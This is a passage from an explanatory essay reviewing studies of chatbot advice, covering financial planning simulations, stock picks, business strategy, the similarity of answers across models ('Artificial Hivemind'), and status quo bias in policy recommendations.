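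The researchers then simulated 1,000 working lives and retirements, starting at age 22. For each year of each life, they took a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. Another model turned the written answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then added random job changes, pay changes and market returns, and the person began the next year in the resulting situation. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

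Choukhmane and colleagues compared these simulated lives with the survey respondents' actual finances and with life-cycle theory. Under this theory, people should keep their spending fairly steady by saving while they earn and drawing on those savings later, and should usually hold fewer shares as they get older. The advice matched the theory's broad principles better than most respondents' behavior did. More than 99% of the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. Shares made up about 65% of their investments on average, and this proportion fell after age 45. The simulated people reached retirement with over $1 million, while many real respondents, at every age, had little saved.

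The researchers point out that models might instead have validated people's existing habits to keep them engaged. Baldinger also raised the possibility that sycophantic answers would leave investment behavior unchanged. But in both studies the models mostly recommended what economists recommend. De Silva's explanation fits the training-text view. He told Stanford GSB, his business school, that many of the texts a model is trained on describe how most people don't save enough.

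The advice was much worse when people's circumstances changed. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article by Vereckey for MIT Sloan, gives the example of people who lost their jobs. The models advised them to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. Some cut makes sense because people often return to work at lower pay, but savings exist partly to cover a gap in income. The models were better at telling people to build an emergency fund than at telling them when to use it. They recommended one so often that ready cash came up in 83% of the answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it.

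The models also tended to leave portfolios alone when price changes shifted the mix of shares and bonds. If someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares double, shares go from 60% of the total to 75%. An adviser would normally suggest selling some shares to buy bonds. The models also recommended that retirees spend their savings too slowly, often following the popular rule of withdrawing 3% or 4% a year.

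All of these faults involve rules of thumb. Choukhmane and colleagues cite Choi, who found in 2022 that popular personal finance books often depart from economic theory. Popular and expert advice agree that people should save more and diversify, and the models gave that advice well. Where the two differ, the models seem to have followed the popular version. The models did better when the researchers wrote a detailed request that referred to life-cycle planning. Spending became steadier and the rules of thumb less common, though the portfolios still drifted.

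Some of the weakness may come from the test. The researchers limited answers to 200 words, used GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, and gave it no memory of earlier years. A financial adviser who had to answer a stranger's note in 200 words would probably rely on rules of thumb too.

The advice varied between people, but not always for good reasons. The models recommended fewer shares in response to requests written by women, which left the women with about 4% less wealth at age 60. To separate the effect of gender from that of the questions, Choukhmane and colleagues added a random label, such as "I am a man", to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shares came from what men and women wrote, and a third from the label alone. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some difference may be justified, because women and men differ in life expectancy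 and income risk, but a model that adjusts for this should make the adjustment explicit.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found more tailoring when the models were given the relevant facts. They asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investors who differed in risk preference, home country, experience and other characteristics. The models generally took the important differences into account, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. The portfolios' past returns were about as good as those of professionally managed portfolios. Matching a portfolio to a stated taste for risk is presumably easier than working out how much someone should spend after losing a job.

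### A different question about the same money

Chatbots give much less sensible advice when people ask which stocks to buy. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose share prices had been rising, and chose companies mainly by how much media attention they received. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) lists the models as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and reports that all four recommended only a few assets.

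Carlin and colleagues found no significant difference between the portfolios' returns and what stocks of that type would normally earn, so the investors would have taken extra risk without any clear reward. This is nearly the same mistake that Baldinger's assistant helped people correct. Both studies included ChatGPT and Gemini.

Whether common advice is good probably depends on the specific question. The most common answer to "How should I invest my savings?" is also the experts' answer. But the most common answer to "Which stocks should I buy?" is a list of companies in the news, while most finance professors would advise against picking stocks at all. Common advice therefore has to be defended separately for each question people ask, rather than for a whole subject such as investing. A small change of wording can move someone from advice that experts support to advice that they don't.

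### How far models agree with experts about strategy

Strategy has no equivalent of the index fund, but people experienced in judging businesses agree to some extent about which ones look promising. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share their opinions. They used 60 AI-written business models and 60 that people had entered in a competition. Human experts and language models compared pairs from the same industry and picked the one they judged more likely to succeed.

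Single judgments by a model were unreliable. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that models often changed their pick when the researchers reversed the order of the businesses. In the AI-written set, GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent, picking the same business 80.9% of the time, while Claude 2 did so 42.2% of the time with a basic prompt. In the competition set, GPT-3.5 did so only 29.9% of the time with one prompt.

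Doshi and colleagues then combined many judgments from models by five companies, varying the prompts and assigning the models roles such as founder or investor. The combined scores had a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' scores in both sets, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The models' scores therefore account for about 45% of the variation in the experts' scores. For rankings, the correlation was 0.463 for the AI-written businesses and 0.72 for the competition entries.

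A founder or investor may care only about which business ranks first. The combined models picked the same top business as the experts in five of ten industries in the AI-written set and four of ten in the competition set. People without expertise matched the experts in two of ten in the AI-written set. If each industry had six entries, as the totals suggest, guessing would match the experts' first choice in one or two industries out of ten. So the models did better than chance, but an entrepreneur who relied on their top pick would have chosen a different business than the experts did at least half the time.

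This moderately supports the defense. The combined preference of many models is a reasonable clue to what experts would prefer, even in strategy, although combining models can't remove errors they share. The models in the study are also old, and current ones may be more consistent. Better models wouldn't fix the main limitation, which is that Doshi and colleagues measured agreement with experts' predictions of success and didn't track which businesses succeeded.

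### Ten rivals with the same good advice

Advice that an expert would endorse for one firm can fail when the firm's rivals receive it too. Suppose ten similar builders work in one town. The premium segment, distinctive houses and extensions, is worth 100 a year in profit, and the low-cost segment is worth 60. Firms in each segment share its profit equally. A builder who ignored the competition would choose the premium segment, and most advisers would recommend it. If all ten choose it on a chatbot's advice, each earns 10, and nobody earns the 60 available in the low-cost segment.

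The next table shows what each firm earns under other splits.

| Firms in premium | Firms in low-cost | Profit per premium firm | Profit per low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | none |
| 9 | 1 | 11.1 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20.0 | 12.0 |

With six premium firms and four low-cost ones, every firm earns at least 15, compared with 10 when all ten chose premium. This is also the only split in which no firm could earn more by switching. A premium firm that moved to the low-cost segment would be one of five there and earn 12 instead of 16.7. A low-cost firm that moved to premium would be one of seven and earn 14.3 instead of 15.

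A model with no information about any of these firms could do almost as well. If it recommended the premium segment at random to 60% of the builders who asked, each would earn 15.96 on average, because both segments would almost always attract at least one builder. If preference tuning raised that share to 95%, the average would fall to about 12.4, because there would be a 60% chance that no builder chose the low-cost segment. Mode collapse therefore lowers average earnings in this town, even though the model most often recommends the more valuable segment.

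The harm depends on how many firms take the advice. If three of the ten ask a chatbot and choose premium, the other seven can still split so that the town ends up with six and four. The loss appears only when more than six follow the chatbot, or when the others don't notice what their rivals have chosen. Real markets are also less rigid than this one. Several builders doing distinctive work might attract more customers who want it, and a firm that is losing money can change course, though not quickly if it has already hired an architect and let its fast crew go. The models' strong preference for differentiation in the trendslop trials would matter most in a small market where nearly everybody asks them.

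Research on algorithms identified the same problem earlier. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared algorithm can leave people worse off overall even when it is more accurate for each person who uses it. The paper models automated wealth managers that sell when a risk check fails, which pushes prices down and causes further checks to fail. In this model, spreading customers over several AI providers did not reduce the mass selling, but making the automated rules less synchronized did. By analogy, ten builders would gain nothing from consulting ten different chatbots if all ten recommended the premium segment.

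More capable models may make the problem larger. In the simulated financial market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), better models behaved more alike. This made prices more accurate when the models' shared reasoning was sound, but did damage when they had all received the same false information. Regulators have warned of similar herding among small investors. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He (2026) notes that there is little evidence of this so far, but describes how it could happen. If many people consult the same AI system, it may condense varied information into similar answers, making their beliefs and trades more alike.

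This objection mostly doesn't apply to index funds. People who buy VTI aren't competing for a fixed prize, so one person's purchase takes very little from other buyers. There is presumably a limit, because if almost everyone bought the whole market, few investors would study individual companies, and share prices might become less accurate. Gupta worries about mode collapse in finance for a related reason, which is that so much advice is concentrated on a handful of funds.

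### Advice that has to fit

Common advice can also be wrong for someone who isn't competing with others who follow it. The attentive adviser who spotted 60% of exceptions, and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary cases, did worse than a standard answer that was right for 900 people in 1,000. But if the standard answer is right for only 600, the same adviser is right for 540 ordinary cases and 240 exceptions, or 780 people in all. An adviser with that degree of skill does better by looking for exceptions whenever the standard answer is right for less than about 86% of people. "Buy a diversified fund" may well be right for more than 86% of people with long-term savings, but it seems very unlikely that "do distinctive work" is right for that many builders.

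*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), often cited on this point, reports an early field trial in Kenya. The researchers gave randomly chosen small-business owners access to an assistant based on GPT-4 and measured their revenues and profits. A February 2024 draft lists 640 entrepreneurs, but a later account by the Harvard Business School AI Institute says over 300.

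In a working-paper version, Otis and colleagues reported that owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15% from the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, could not rule out an average effect of zero. These results are compatible because, if the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero when small firms' profits vary so much.

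According to Otis and colleagues, the difference came from which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. An owner with good judgment can take ten common suggestions, discard the eight that don't suit the business and profit from the other two, while an owner without it may try the wrong ones and lose money. On this reading, the assistant left owners to fit the advice to their businesses themselves, although they had asked for help with that.

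The trial doesn't prove that the advice was too generic, because nobody compared it with advice written for each business. Struggling owners may have chosen sensibly but lacked the money to carry out their choices properly. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which can use much more information about a business and might do more to tailor the advice themselves. The two figures describe results from one early assistant, but they are a reason to worry that advice can be harmless on average and still hurt the people who most need it.

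### When the defense holds

Common advice deserves trust when experts agree on it, when the right answer depends little on the person's circumstances, and when nobody loses if everyone follows it. Many questions the builder might ask meet all three conditions. For example, a chatbot should keep giving every builder the generic advice to get a signed contract before ordering materials, since the advice is sound and no builder is worse off when rivals do the same.

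Other advice meets only some of these conditions. Economists broadly agree that people should draw on savings when they lose a job, and no harm results if everyone who can afford to does so. But how much to spend depends on the size of the savings, the chance of finding work and the likely pay, so a standard answer will often be wrong. A list of stocks that are often in the news lacks expert agreement, so it fails whether or not it meets the other conditions.

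Advising every builder to offer distinctive work has three problems. Research on strategy and performance has reached little consensus, the right choice is different for a builder whose main customer must accept the lowest bid, and the premium segment becomes less profitable with each firm that enters it. Advice about what to study has similar problems. A degree that leads to well-paid work for most graduates may be wrong for a particular student, and it may stop paying so well if every applicant gets the same recommendation.

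When experts agree about the effects of a public policy, their agreement supports a standard answer about those effects, but not about whether the policy should go ahead. Economists might agree about what canceling student debt would cost and who would gain, and still disagree about whether it would be fair to people who had already repaid their loans.

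## Whether models agree more than people do

If five chatbots all recommend distinctive work to the builder, they may share a habit, or most competent advisers, including human consultants, might give the same answer. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a matched baseline, such as how often people agree on the same question. Suppose two models give the same recommendation 80% of the time. They are unusually uniform if two human consultants agree 50% of the time, but slightly more varied than people if the consultants agree 85% of the time.

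### Measuring closeness of meaning

Researchers who compare long answers usually start, as Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3, by having an embedding model turn each text into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity then measures how far two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) / (|a| × |b|).

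Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but these examples use two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Identical texts score 1. To measure how similar a set of answers is, researchers average the score over every pair, which for 50 answers means 1,225 pairs.

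Shared ideas raise the score, but so can a shared topic, language, length or tone. Answers on opposite sides of the student debt question could therefore score high, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their ideas.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. In the main test, they gave 100 of these queries to 25 models and collected 50 answers per query from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

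The researchers also counted how many models had written the 50 most similar answers to each query. If every model had its own distinct style and ideas, all 50 might come from one model. On average, they came from about eight.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different queries, which typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This is weak evidence that 0.8 is very high, because an answer that introduces an invented religion has little in common with one about doubling the oxygen in the air, whoever writes them. Any two people who answered the same query and stayed on the subject would also score far above 0.2.

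A more informative comparison within the study groups a sample of queries by how many reasonable answers people said each one had. The models' average similarity was 0.800 for queries where at least one person said more than 20, and 0.837 for the others. The gap would presumably be larger if models used the whole range of good answers. But the grouping is rough, because one person's opinion was enough to put a query in the first group, and people often disagreed widely about the same query.

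### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replaced the unrelated pairs with pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For instance, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. They sorted the original study's answers by idea twice, once with a clustering program that used the embeddings and once with a language model that read the texts.

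Pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. Between 20% and 32% of these same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same prompt therefore explains only part of the similarity.

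This baseline is better than unrelated answers, but people would probably exceed it too, because it leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and any group of writers will produce some of those. If 90% of pairs with the same idea score above 0.8, an overall figure of 61.2% would mean that between 50% and 59% of the pairs shared an idea. Whether that is a lot depends on how often two people would choose the same idea. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the 61.2% covers pairs from one model, while the different-idea pairs could come from two models.

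In the original study's main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for nearly the same thing, 50 times each, and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. There were 37 different comparisons in all, most of them rare.

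Much of that long tail came from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one, 85.1% chose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize such shares with the effective number of choices,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of each choice. Two equally common choices give 2. If a model recommended distinctive work to 95% of builders and price to 5%, the result would be about 1.2. For the single metaphors it was 1.86, so the answers were more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. In the original study's own data, a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers that the researchers could obtain, and weaving in only 3.3%.

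The criticism therefore corrects how the answers were described but does not show that they are varied. It does matter for making them more varied, because a model that occasionally offers another metaphor can presumably be led to do so more often, and rewording the prompt did raise measured variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the original example made models look more uniform than most topics would.

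They raise a similar objection to the count of models. If the 50 most similar answers were drawn at random from all 1,250, about 22 of the 25 models would appear on average. Eight appeared, which is closer to one than to 22. But nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a human group might also favor that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the crowdworkers' submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

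Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* on October 6, 2026, shortly after this criticism appeared. They accept that some convergence between models is "statistically expected", but still write that different models give strikingly similar answers and describe a main cluster about rivers and a secondary one about weavers.

### People answering the same prompts

A third group, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), has since supplied much of the missing comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection of chats in which volunteers had written the answers. They gave each prompt 50 times to each of 23 models and measured similarity with the same embedding model as the earlier studies.

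| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

The fairest comparison is between pairs of different people and pairs of different models, and the models' answers were more alike by 0.093. This was true in 12 of the 13 languages; the exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than two people were. The other eight all involved very small models that often wrote nonsense outside English, which lowers the score.

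No person answered the same prompt 50 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.857. Davey and colleagues still consider it useful to compare one model with many people, because most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model. A hundred builders who each ask a different friend get the variety shown in the first row of the table, but only the variety in the third row if they all ask one chatbot.

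The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and length can affect similarity. For the same-model comparison, Davey and colleagues checked for this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, trying other embedding models and counting shared four-letter strings, and the gap remained each time. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models, which is fairer, so it has less support. Each prompt also had only about three human answers, and the study covered only 23 models that anyone can download, which leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

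*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were also much more alike than people's, even after allowing for how the answers were structured. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' first ideas already varied less than people's. Ten people's first ideas covered about nine distinct combinations of categories on average, and those from ten runs of a model covered fewer. The gap was roughly twice as large for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the first idea, each model run moved through new categories about as fast as a person did.

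That detail matters to the builder, who will probably get one recommendation and may not ask for nine more. A model that could eventually suggest every sensible strategy would still give most builders the same one if its first suggestion were always the same.

### What readers highlight

An adviser also has to decide which parts of a client's story matter. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, tested something close to this. They asked 18 models to rank every sentence in 120 web documents by importance. Readers had highlighted passages in the same documents for their own purposes, producing 2,523 sets of highlights.

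Because both readers and models may favor early sentences or sentences of a certain length, some agreement would occur by accident. The researchers estimated this by repeatedly swapping each chosen sentence for others of similar position and length. Their measure is

excess agreement = (shared sentences − sentences expected to be shared by chance) / sentences each party chose.

In a typical document, each reader and each model chose 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had about 4.1 choices in common, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so their excess agreement was about 0.04. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had about 8.7 in common, compared with 5.9 expected by chance, so their excess agreement was 0.20.

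Those two models were unusually close. The median for all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the readers' figure. For pairs of small models it was 0.041, almost the same as the readers'. Simple programs that pick out sentences by fixed rules didn't agree with each other beyond chance, so the result isn't a general feature of automatic methods.

The size of the gap depends on how the sentences were selected. Each model's set contained its top-ranked sentences, but readers didn't rank their highlights, so when a reader had marked too many, the researchers kept a random selection. When they applied the same random selection to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the gap between that pair and readers fell from 0.163 to 0.082, still clearly above zero.

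A harder problem is that only the models were given a task. Every model was asked to pick out what was important, while one reader may have been looking for a quotation and another for a statistic. Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested how much a shared goal matters by changing a model's instructions. The model kept 91% of its agreement with itself when they reworded the request, but only 39% when they asked it to predict what a reader would highlight rather than to identify what was important. A shared goal probably accounts for a good part of the models' agreement. Consultants advising the same builder would also share a goal, and might agree more than these readers did.

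None of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. If the models agreed with each other because they were better at finding what matters to people, they should also have agreed more with readers. Models from 2026 agreed with readers almost three times as much as models from 2024, but agreement between models rose just as fast, from 0.056 to 0.178, and started from a higher level. The newer models in the study were also mostly larger and from different companies, so their age may not explain these increases.

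### Six questions about the same trades

The comparison closest to professional judgment comes from finance. In an earlier project, 164 research teams used the same records of 720 million trades in a European stock-index future to test the same six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over time. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions and obtained 158 complete sets of results.

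There is no single correct way to do this work. A researcher must decide, for example, how to measure a trend, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose the builder's profit was 10, then 5, then 10. A straight line fitted to the three years is flat, but the average yearly change is +25%, because profit first fell by half and then doubled. Both methods are common, and someone who saw only the final figure couldn't tell which one produced it.

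The next table gives the estimated yearly change in each feature. The spread is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which leaves out the most extreme results on both sides.

| Feature of the market | Median, GPT-5.2 (%) | Median, teams (%) | Spread, GPT-5.2 (points) | Spread, teams (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Trading cost (realized spread) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
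| Clients' share of trading | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' trading cost | −0.8 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

On five of the six questions, GPT-5.2's results were less spread out than the teams'. But the middle half of its results covered a narrower range than the teams' on only three questions, an equal range on one and a wider range on two. Some of the teams' spread came from a few extreme estimates, so the last row overstates how far typical researchers disagreed.

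The analysis code shows where the uniformity came from. To measure a trend, GPT-5.2 mostly fitted a straight line to the raw figures, while the teams split more evenly between that method and averaging relative changes. The model hardly ever used daily data, which many teams did, and it rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading. When Huang and colleagues matched each analysis to the nearest one on a standard list and compared the results, the spread of the model's results on clients' use of market orders shrank from 120.2 points to 0.5. The runs made nearly the same main choices, so the wide spread in the table probably came from details that weren't on the list.

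Huang and colleagues call the model's departures from human practice "errors", but they don't claim that the teams were right. Some of the human choices were debatable, and a model that avoids them might do better. The study mainly compares many runs of one model with many teams. Three earlier OpenAI models made similar choices, but the study doesn't compare models from different companies. Its design matches the builder's situation if every firm in town asks the same chatbot, but it doesn't show what would happen if the firms asked different chatbots.

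### Chatbots and web search

Before chatbots, the builder might have typed the question into a search engine and read several pages. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the range of claims people would meet in chatbot answers with the range they would meet in search results. They gave 27 systems 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Another model broke the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped those that meant the same thing. For comparison, they used up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic.

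Whole-text similarity can rate two answers as alike because they share a style, even when they make different claims. Counting claims avoids this problem. Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims, using the same measure as in the metaphor example. A system that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, while one that makes a few of them most of the time scores much lower. They also adjusted the sample sizes, because larger samples from a varied source include more of its rare claims.

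GPT-5, the most varied system, averaged 2,621. The search pages averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave at least 18.7% less varied information than Google, but 2,621 is 15.7% less than 3,110. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the size adjustment favored the models.

The variety of claims increased over about three years of releases in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Gemma 3, so the gap with search was narrowing. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to larger models memorizing more. But false claims also count toward variety, and smaller models may make more of them. Some of the web pages were presumably wrong too, and their false claims also count.

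Few people read 40 pages, and even fewer send 200 prompts, so the comparison describes what many people would see collectively. A builder who reads only the top search result will see less variety than one who has a long conversation with GPT-5.

The increase in variety is compatible with the highlighting study, in which newer models agreed with each other more. Wright and colleagues measured how many different claims one system makes across many prompts, while Nakayashiki and Watanabe measured whether two systems mark the same sentences as important. Two newer models might each suggest twenty strategies for a building firm, where older models suggested ten, and still rank the same one first.

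### How far the findings apply to advice

Metaphors are a poor guide to advice, because a river is no better or worse a metaphor for one person than for another, and a repeated metaphor costs nobody any money. The larger set of queries in *Artificial Hivemind* also includes few requests for advice. Creative writing accounted for 58% of the queries, personal advice for 4.1% and decision support for 2.2%, and a query could belong to several categories. One of the decisions was whether to buy new Zara sneakers or used Adidas ones.

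*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) uses a question nearer to public policy. It asked models from eight families for the best or most promising response to climate change, in 64 wordings with 50 answers each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Unlike a similarity score, these topics can show which options become rarer after a model's later training. But the study's baseline is the base model, so it doesn't measure whether people would name a wider range of solutions. Researchers have also compared people's and models' public comments on proposed regulations, which are closer still to policy advice.

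The highlighting and finance studies are probably more relevant to the builder, because advice depends on which facts an adviser notices and how the adviser analyzes them. Suppose the builder mentions, near the end of the description, that the main customer is a council that must accept the lowest bid. If several models all focus on the rivals' lower bids and overlook the council, they will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the advice look sound. The finance results show how a shared default can have this effect without appearing in the answer. But highlighting a web page is different from reading a client's account of a problem, and the finance teams were not trying to help anyone decide what to do.

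Models probably agree with each other more than people do on many open-ended tasks. Studies comparing models with people found this using quite different measures, and the studies have different weaknesses. It is much less certain that the gap is as large for advice. Consultants have a common goal, often a similar education, and in some cases have read the same management books, so they may agree with each other more than volunteers or casual readers do.

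A direct test would give the same cases to several models and a group of experienced advisers, and compare their recommendations instead of their wording. It would need to report clear and disputed cases separately. Suppose that in half of the cases the right course is obvious and any two advisers, human or model, agree. In the other half, two people agree 50% of the time and two models 90%. The overall figures would be 75% and 95%, a gap of 20 points, which understates the 40-point gap in the disputed cases, where the builder would most want a second opinion.

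## Whether advice leans toward fashion, caution or the existing plan

When models give the same advice, it can be bold or cautious, and researchers have reported both. In tests of business strategy, models favor options that sound modern and ambitious, such as differentiation and a long-term focus. In tests of public policy, they are reluctant to endorse anything new. The same chatbot may therefore give a builder bold advice about moving upmarket but cautious advice about whether the town should ban cars from the high street.

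"Caution" can mean several things. *CogBias* (2026) defines status quo bias as a preference for the current state over the alternatives, and omission bias as a tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. A model can also seem cautious because it recommends only small adjustments, or because it won't take a position. Claude Sonnet and Muse mostly wouldn't take one when Pradhan and colleagues asked them about policy.

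### The same plan, existing or new

In October 2026, Wynes, Shah and Milardović at the University of Waterloo in Canada published the main test of status quo bias in this kind of advice. They wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and put each to at least six of 11 models, for 54,888 prompts in all (ScholarPeer, *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo*, 2026).

The policy queries were a controlled experiment. In one version, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. One chatbot advised against both introducing the pause and repealing it. The effects on birds and emissions are the same in both versions, so no argument about either can justify both answers. The chatbot's preference must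 have changed because of which option was already in place, or because of the change in wording that goes with it.

Wynes and colleagues built 24 such dilemmas from four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality), three roles for the user and two phrasings. They gave each dilemma to six models with the cost set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Another model sorted the 28,800 replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

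On average, the models advised going ahead with 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. The midpoint is 52%, so the models were close to neutral on the plans themselves, and nearly all of the lean came from whether a plan was labelled existing or new. If an adviser approved any plan that sacrificed emissions savings up to a set limit, these averages would put the limit at 34% of the savings for a new plan and 70% for an existing one. Differences between models accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

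DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. This overstates the result, because 7.5 is a ratio of odds, while the rate of approval only doubled. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages is also lower, at about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66). The larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that makes comparisons within each dilemma, which usually gives a higher ratio than pooled averages.

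People have the same bias. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) describes an experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. This difference in description affected ratings more than whether participants cycled or regularly drove. So the Waterloo result doesn't establish that models favor existing plans more than people do. Testing that would require a human group to answer the same 24 dilemmas.

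An adviser who knows only that a policy is already in place can also reasonably give it some credit. Such a policy has usually survived some scrutiny, people have adapted to it, and repealing it would take time and money. Giving it so much credit that the approval rate doubles is harder to defend.

The bias doesn't always work against the climate either. In the turbine example, refusing the new pause protects the emissions savings, while keeping the existing one gives up some of them. The researchers worry that because most existing arrangements produce high emissions, a preference for them would, over many decisions, slow the move to lower emissions.

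### Electric cars, recipes and heating

The results for everyday queries were more mixed. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. Wynes says the same was true "in almost every jurisdiction".

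The Norwegian half of this comparison is a very demanding test, because 95% of the new passenger cars registered in Norway in the first ten months of 2026 were electric, according to *I 31 kommuner er det ikke solgt en eneste fossilbil i år* (Øystese, 2026). A chatbot that suggested a petrol car or a hybrid to one Norwegian in ten would be recommending electric cars less often than that. Canada is a better test, since electric cars have a much smaller share of the market there and a chatbot could easily have recommended too many.

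Sales are also an imperfect standard for advice, because people don't always buy what suits them. Someone who asks a chatbot may be less sure about electric cars than the average buyer, and for good reasons, such as long drives or having nowhere to charge. A model also learns from text written over many years, mostly when fewer people bought electric cars, so it could be repeating an out-of-date picture of the market without preferring the status quo.

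The researchers also varied the car the user already owned. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone replacing an electric car, a result the researchers call tentative. The old car is relevant because its owner probably has a charger at home and has shown that an electric car fits their life. The result is therefore not necessarily status quo bias.

Recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of status quo bias. About 40% of the recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps, so chatbots do not seem to resist greener choices in general. The clear evidence of the bias comes only from the policy dilemmas, where the researchers told the model what was already in place.

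### Comments on proposed regulations

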